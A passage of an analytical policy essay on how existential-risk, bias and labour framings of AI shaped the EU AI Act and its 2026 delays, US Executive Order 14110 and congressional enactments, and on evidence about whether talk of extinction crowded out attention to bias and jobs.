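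The wording from the G7 and from Bletchley appears almost unchanged in the compromise text of 6 December, and again in the European Commission's text of Recital 110. Shared wording is much firmer evidence of influence than a shared theme, since two groups can independently worry about the same thing. Language from international diplomacy reached the final negotiation of a binding EU law in about five weeks, which supports the view that the events of 2023 opened the way for rules on large-scale risk.

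The wording also gives some support to the view that companies steered the discussion, because leading AI companies had accepted an early version of the list, though only as a promise without penalties. The EU added fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, after some of the same companies had lobbied for lighter rules.

Very little of the existential-risk framing entered binding law in its original form. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists systemic risks from general-purpose AI models but does not mention extinction. The largest harm it names could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The list also includes harmful bias and discrimination, so a regulator could in principle treat a discriminatory model as a systemic risk. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but impose no duties.

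The Commission then had to decide how companies could comply. In October 2024 it appointed Yoshua Bengio, who was already leading the scientific report on AI safety, to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice, as Bareis and colleagues note. Companies that sign the finished code, published in July 2025, must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among the four, although companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The focus therefore narrowed in the code, after legislators had finished their work.

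### The last rules written were among the first to apply

Legislators changed the Act's timetable in 2026, and the change affected the framings very differently.

| Rule | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
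| Data governance and other duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duty to inform workers about such systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delays come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed on 8 July. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, supports this. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026.

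Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. She considers the rules on high-risk systems excessive, so she would have preferred legislators to fix them.

But the extra time has a lasting drawback for people worried about bias. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before then exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that sells a hiring program before December 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers employers, who may therefore not have to tell workers about the program. Existing systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

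One part of the Omnibus supports the bias framing by allowing more organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, a company may be unable to tell whether its software treats one group worse than another. Legislators also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

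Two explanations fit the timetable about equally well. Governments may favour the risks that cost the economy least to regulate. Rules on high-risk uses affect thousands of businesses across Europe, while those on systemic risk affect only a few developers, most of them American, and the Omnibus openly mentions competitiveness and innovation. The high-risk rules may also simply be harder to administer. They need standards for many kinds of product and authorities in 27 countries, whereas one office in Brussels can supervise a few developers using a code of practice. The delay therefore does not show that legislators had come to care more about catastrophe than about discrimination.

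### Executive Order 14110

The most important US text of the period was an executive order, which is weaker than a law passed by Congress. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, included all three framings but could not give them equal force. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already granted that power.

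Biden applied the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to the most powerful models. Companies had to tell the government if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

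The order defined the models it was meant for by the dangers they posed: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Loss of control thus appeared in an American document with legal force, but as a national security issue, which the fifth explanation would predict.

The sections on workers and civil rights mostly required agencies to write reports and guidance. The Department of Labor was to study how government could support people who lost their jobs to AI, publish best practices for employers, and advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI. Housing officials were to explain how existing law applied to tenant-screening software. Such guidance created no new duties for employers or landlords, but it can matter because they already had to obey civil rights law.

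When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had passed the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Three days later, Trump signed his own order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias". It kept the word "bias", which now referred to the complaint that conservative news outlets had been making about chatbots.

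A framing gets further when it is written into a statute than into an executive order, because a statute is harder to undo. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with a signature, less than 15 months after it was issued. The EU needed nearly eight months, and the agreement of Parliament and the Council, to postpone and adjust parts of the AI Act.

### What Congress enacted

Congress passed no general AI law between January 2020 and March 2025, but *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), analyzed 147 AI-related enactments from that period. AGORA is ETO's archive of AI laws and policies, and ETO is part of CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy helped launch.

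Most of the 147 enactments came from Congress's annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the armed forces. Many are single sections of those acts rather than separate laws. Some have little to do with AI. One lets the defence secretary fund education for school cadets in 13 subjects, including AI.

Congress mostly asked agencies to study AI, assess its effects, support research and training, bring people together, and write further plans. It seldom set requirements that an AI system had to meet. In one typical section, it told the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels regularly and report on how they affected its missions.

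ETO distinguished risks, which are features of a system such as bias or poor security, from harms, which are the results in the real world. About twice as many enactments addressed risks as addressed harms. These were the most common of each:

| Rank | Risks | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security | Harm to health or safety |
| 2 | Reliability | Violation of rights or liberties |
| 3 | Safety | Harm to infrastructure |

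ETO's risk labels can be misleading. "Safety" includes making sure that military systems can operate without GPS, as well as reviewing ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. The examples under "violation of rights or liberties" are mostly about online exploitation and deepfakes rather than bias, and one concerns Chinese AI companies that support detention camps in Xinjiang. Bias is not among the three leading risks. Jobs appear in an example that involves studying how smart manufacturing affects factory employment, not protecting jobs.

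These results strongly support the view that governments took up the risks that fitted their existing aims. They may also partly reflect how Congress works. Congress has to pass a defence act every year, so people often try to attach AI proposals to it, and military proposals are the easiest to attach.

The defence act of December 2022 brought the extinction framing into American law, though few people noticed. It included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The law required the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, to assess such threats, including nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. They also had to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal response plans and test it in an exercise. RAND carried out the assessment, and its 2024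 report covered AI.

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot cannot have prompted the bill. This is modest evidence for the influence of a patient network of experts, although COVID-19 had also made legislators more interested in catastrophes. The law gave all its tasks to the government and required nothing of AI companies.

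### What a count of laws is worth

AI policy appears to have grown steadily when measured by counts of legislation. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, 21 per cent more than in 2023 and about nine times as many as in 2016. The number of AI laws in American states rose from one in 2016 to 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The Index's previous edition counted 181 AI bills in Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022.

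The rise is far too large to be an artifact of counting, so it confirms that AI reached the agenda, but it does not show which framing brought it there. A minister who praises start-ups and a backbencher who fears mass unemployment can each add one mention. Much of the growth in state laws came from rules on deepfakes, which belong to none of the three framings. A search for "artificial intelligence" would also pick up the grants for school cadets, but could miss a strict law on "automated employment decision tools", the term New York City used.

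The number of AI laws can rise while protection falls. For example, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by passing another law, which added to the count.

### The three framings side by side

| Framing | Report | Summit text | Introduced bill | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), on loss of control | Bletchley Declaration (2023), on "unintended issues of control" | California's SB 1047 (2024), vetoed | EU AI Act (2024), duties for models with systemic risk |
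| Bias | White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Bletchley Declaration (2023), on fairness and bias | Algorithmic Accountability Act (2019, 2022 and 2023), not passed | New York City's Local Law 144 (2021), audits of hiring software |
| Labour | White House report on AI, automation and the economy (2016) | G7 leaders' statement in Apulia (2024), requesting a plan on AI and work | No Robot Bosses Act in the US Senate (2023), not passed | EU Platform Work Directive (2024), human decisions on dismissal |

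Each framing reached every level at least once, so listing their successes does not rank them. How much the subject of each warning changed from start to end is more revealing. The warning about bias changed least. Researchers complained that software treated some groups worse than others, and the laws require somebody to check for that.

The labour framing kept its name but changed its subject, from people whose jobs might disappear to people who still have one.

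Some of the concerns behind the existential risk framing reached binding law, but without that label. The AI Act's duties cover loss of control and bind some of the world's most powerful companies, but negotiators described the danger in terms of cities and markets. The American law that does mention human extinction required the government to assess and prepare for catastrophes, but it did not regulate AI.

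## Did talk of extinction crowd out bias and jobs?

By 2024 all three framings had reached binding law somewhere, so talk of extinction clearly did not keep out bias and jobs. Critics feared a loss that is harder to see, because they thought rules on discrimination and work would have gone further if officials had spent less of 2023 discussing extinction.

### The fear that Congress would act only once

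The critics' argument, like theories of agenda-setting, starts from the fact that legislators have limited time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made this point in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He described a feeling that campaigners would get only "one shot" at a technology issue before Congress lost interest. If that is right, every hearing on superintelligence uses up part of a short policy window, and people harmed by biased software may wait years for the next window.

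Deborah Raji told Politico that the focus on existential danger would also lead to the wrong remedies. She expected licensing to entrench the largest AI companies, and requiring a licence to build advanced models would do little to help a tenant rejected by screening software.

Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, reported on a speech that Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave in Berlin that June. He understood her to be describing an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance to threats that might never arrive. Sarah Myers West made a similar complaint in AI Now Institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, saying that industry figures who talk about future AI "position accountability right out into the future".

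Joy Buolamwini was more specific about what bias campaigners stood to lose. She said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, collected her remark with about ten similar ones and complained that almost nobody had offered evidence. He made a partial exception for Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which at least proposed a mechanism. That essay, by four AI researchers, argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a warning from a few famous scientists could draw in everyone else.

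A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### The reply that concern spreads

On one view, the extinction warnings drew more attention to every AI harm, because policymakers' attention is limited but AI's share of it can grow. A minister alarmed about extinction may take time from pensions or fisheries, and may then learn about biased hiring software from the same officials who brief them on extinction.

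Some remedies also serve more than one purpose. An essay in TIME pointed out that independent audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system that was escaping human control. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), submitted to senators by the head of the research institute Data & Society, said much the same about testing before release, impact assessments and the option of not using a system. But Haven wanted Congress to begin with present harms. She wrote that politicians who feared nuclear war had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people, and that there was no equivalent evidence for an AI apocalypse.

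In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case as a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. They dispute all four. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and that executives already dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. They also cite California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

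The California example shows that politicians kept working on present harms, but it cannot show that they did as much as they would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues also conceded that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

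Talk of extinction could crowd other harms out of public concern, officials' attention, donors' budgets, or the text of laws. The two sides often argue about different effects, and the best evidence is about public concern.

### Three experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about present problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

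Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. These are the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines:

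| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
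| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

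The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in most comparisons concern about present harms stayed level or rose slightly. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's unadjusted p-value gives a rough range of −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so nobody has retested the drop in Britain.

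Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The paper prompted a public admission from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his view more than a year earlier. He distinguished between individuals and the coalitions that influence policy, and thought talk of extinction had distracted neither. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive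 order, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

### Why a committee is not like a reader

Hearings on bias could disappear even if the public stayed just as worried about it. Survey participants can rate every risk ten out of ten, but committees have limited time. A chair who spends three hours on loss of control cannot spend them on hiring software, and staff have only so many weeks before the next election to find witnesses and write briefings.

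*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reaches a similar judgement. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, regulators and institutional agendas an open question. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas legislators in 2023 heard the warnings for months, often in person.

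A committee can increase the time it spends on AI, though. Suppose it held two hearings on AI one year, both about bias, and six the next, three about bias and three about extinction. A critic of extinction talk could point out that bias fell from all of the hearings to half, while a defender could reply that hearings on bias rose from two to three. Settling this would require knowing how many hearings bias would have received if ChatGPT had arrived without the extinction warnings.

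### Searches, followers and grants

In a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grunewald tried to find evidence beyond people's opinions. He disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to people focused on existential risk than to those focused on current harms. He examined Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, recent policy and the history of environmentalism, and considered none of them conclusive alone.

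For the searches, he used a simple causal model that amounts to this:

interest in a topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + other causes

The term for general interest in AI matters because ChatGPT led people to search for almost everything connected with AI. The number b estimates how searches about existential risk relate to searches for the topic after accounting for that general interest. Grunewald measured it in standard deviations, so b = −0.3 means that an unusually large rise in searches about existential risk goes with a modest fall in searches for the topic.

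He estimated b for 14 topics, advocates and organisations, using data from January 2022 onwards. For ten of them, including "algorithmic bias" (+0.2), he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was clearly positive for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League (+0.3) and the linguist Emily Bender (+0.4), and clearly negative for "copyright" (−0.3) and "AI ethics" (−0.1). These results are more mixed than reassuring, although all the effects were fairly small. He did not include job loss as a topic, so the searches provide no evidence about the labour framing.

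The model works only if the "other causes" of interest in existential risk are unrelated to the other causes of interest in bias. That is unlikely, since one televised hearing could prompt viewers to look up both. Grunewald admitted the model was inaccurate and called its results weak evidence.

He also found that people known for criticizing present harms did not gain Twitter followers more slowly during or after the wave of extinction coverage. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan gained many followers around then. But they may have gained them by arguing against the extinction warnings, in which case the new followers did not necessarily care about housing or hiring.

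Grunewald listed grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to organisations that work on AI's present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded.

| Donor and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
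| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over three years | $1.10 million over two years |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million | None listed |
| MacArthur to Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50 million over two years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00 million over two years | None listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years | $0.35 million over two years |

The grants totaled $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023, so funding did not collapse, but it grew little while interest in AI was booming. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, and Grunewald could not tell whether MacArthur had made its 2023 awards before or after the extinction warnings. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. This was a better sign for these groups, though the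 philanthropies did not say over how many years they would spend the money.

### What officials did with their time

The best evidence of crowding out is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic or existential subjects. Grunewald accepted that this gave the critics some support, but thought an international meeting would naturally choose global dangers, much as environmental summits discuss climate change more than litter. The comparison only partly works, because companies sell the same hiring software in many countries, so any bias in it is an international problem too.

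The warnings also reached individual legislators. After a September 2023 hearing on catastrophic risks, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

The best evidence against crowding out is Biden's executive order, which covered discrimination and job losses as well as the most powerful models. People who worked on bias also kept their access to government. Buolamwini joined Biden for a private discussion of AI in June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, as TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* reports. Haven gave her evidence at the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes.

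By the following spring, extinction had almost disappeared from the Senate's plans. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found that Chuck Schumer's AI road map and its associated material mentioned existential risks just once. The road map's large request for research and innovation funding is more likely than talk of extinction to have crowded out other subjects. Migineishvili and colleagues studied state committee reports, nearly all from 2023 or later, and found that they often discussed discrimination but never loss of control.

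Timing also weakens the critics' case, especially on jobs. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act had failed twice in Congress before 2023. Talk of extinction cannot have displaced proposals that were already failing. The critics' best answer is that these proposals finally had a chance in 2023, because ChatGPT had made legislators willing to act on AI.

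Legal and policy texts offer only ambiguous evidence of crowding out. The EU kept its rules on bias in high-risk systems when it added rules for systemic risk, but its later code of practice left discrimination off the list of dangers that companies must always examine. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped studying bias but kept studying loss of control. Both choices look like crowding out, but the British government was also turning towards national security, which may by itself explain the institute's change.

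Some people worried about extinction think that campaigns about AI ethics hurt efforts to address extinction risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because it associated it with those campaigns. The renaming of the American AI Safety Institute is consistent with this claim, but the essay does not test it.

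### A study that could settle the matter

Researchers could measure crowding out directly by comparing what legislators did after the spring of 2023 with what they did in a baseline period such as 2021 and 2022. They would need to code how much hearing time each framing received, which witnesses committees invited, and the parts of each bill that impose duties or spend money.

Leach has shown that Senate hearings can be coded statement by statement. But the earliest hearing she studied was in May 2023, so her work has no baseline, and she looked for themes instead of counting minutes.

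A codebook would also need finer categories than existing ones. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, sorted each document as short-term, long-term or both. That scheme would group bias with other present harms, and a document with one sentence on superintelligence might count as "both". Coders should instead tag individual passages, using separate categories for discrimination, job losses, working conditions, misuse and loss of control. Ideally, they should not know when each passage was written.

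The study would also need a comparison issue, because the amount of time legislators spend on technology changes for many reasons. Children's safety online is a reasonable choice, since some of the same committees deal with it. Suppose hearing time on AI bias rose from 60 to 90 minutes a quarter while time on children's safety rose from 60 to 120. The estimated effect would be:

(90 − 60) − (120 − 60) = −30 minutes

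Bias would have gained half an hour, but the comparison predicts a gain of one hour. A simple count would show the gain but not the half-hour shortfall.

Talk of extinction might have taken time from children's safety too, which would make the estimate too small. Researchers could check this with a second comparison issue from a committee that heard nothing about extinction. They could also compare committees to see whether bias and jobs lost the most attention where members heard the most about extinction, as they should have if the warnings crowded them out, or gained the most there, as they should have if concern spreads.

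Congress held few hearings on AI before 2023, so the study should include the British and European parliaments to have enough material. The study would still miss Schumer's closed forums and the private meetings where senators heard from Altman and others, unless staff released their notes.
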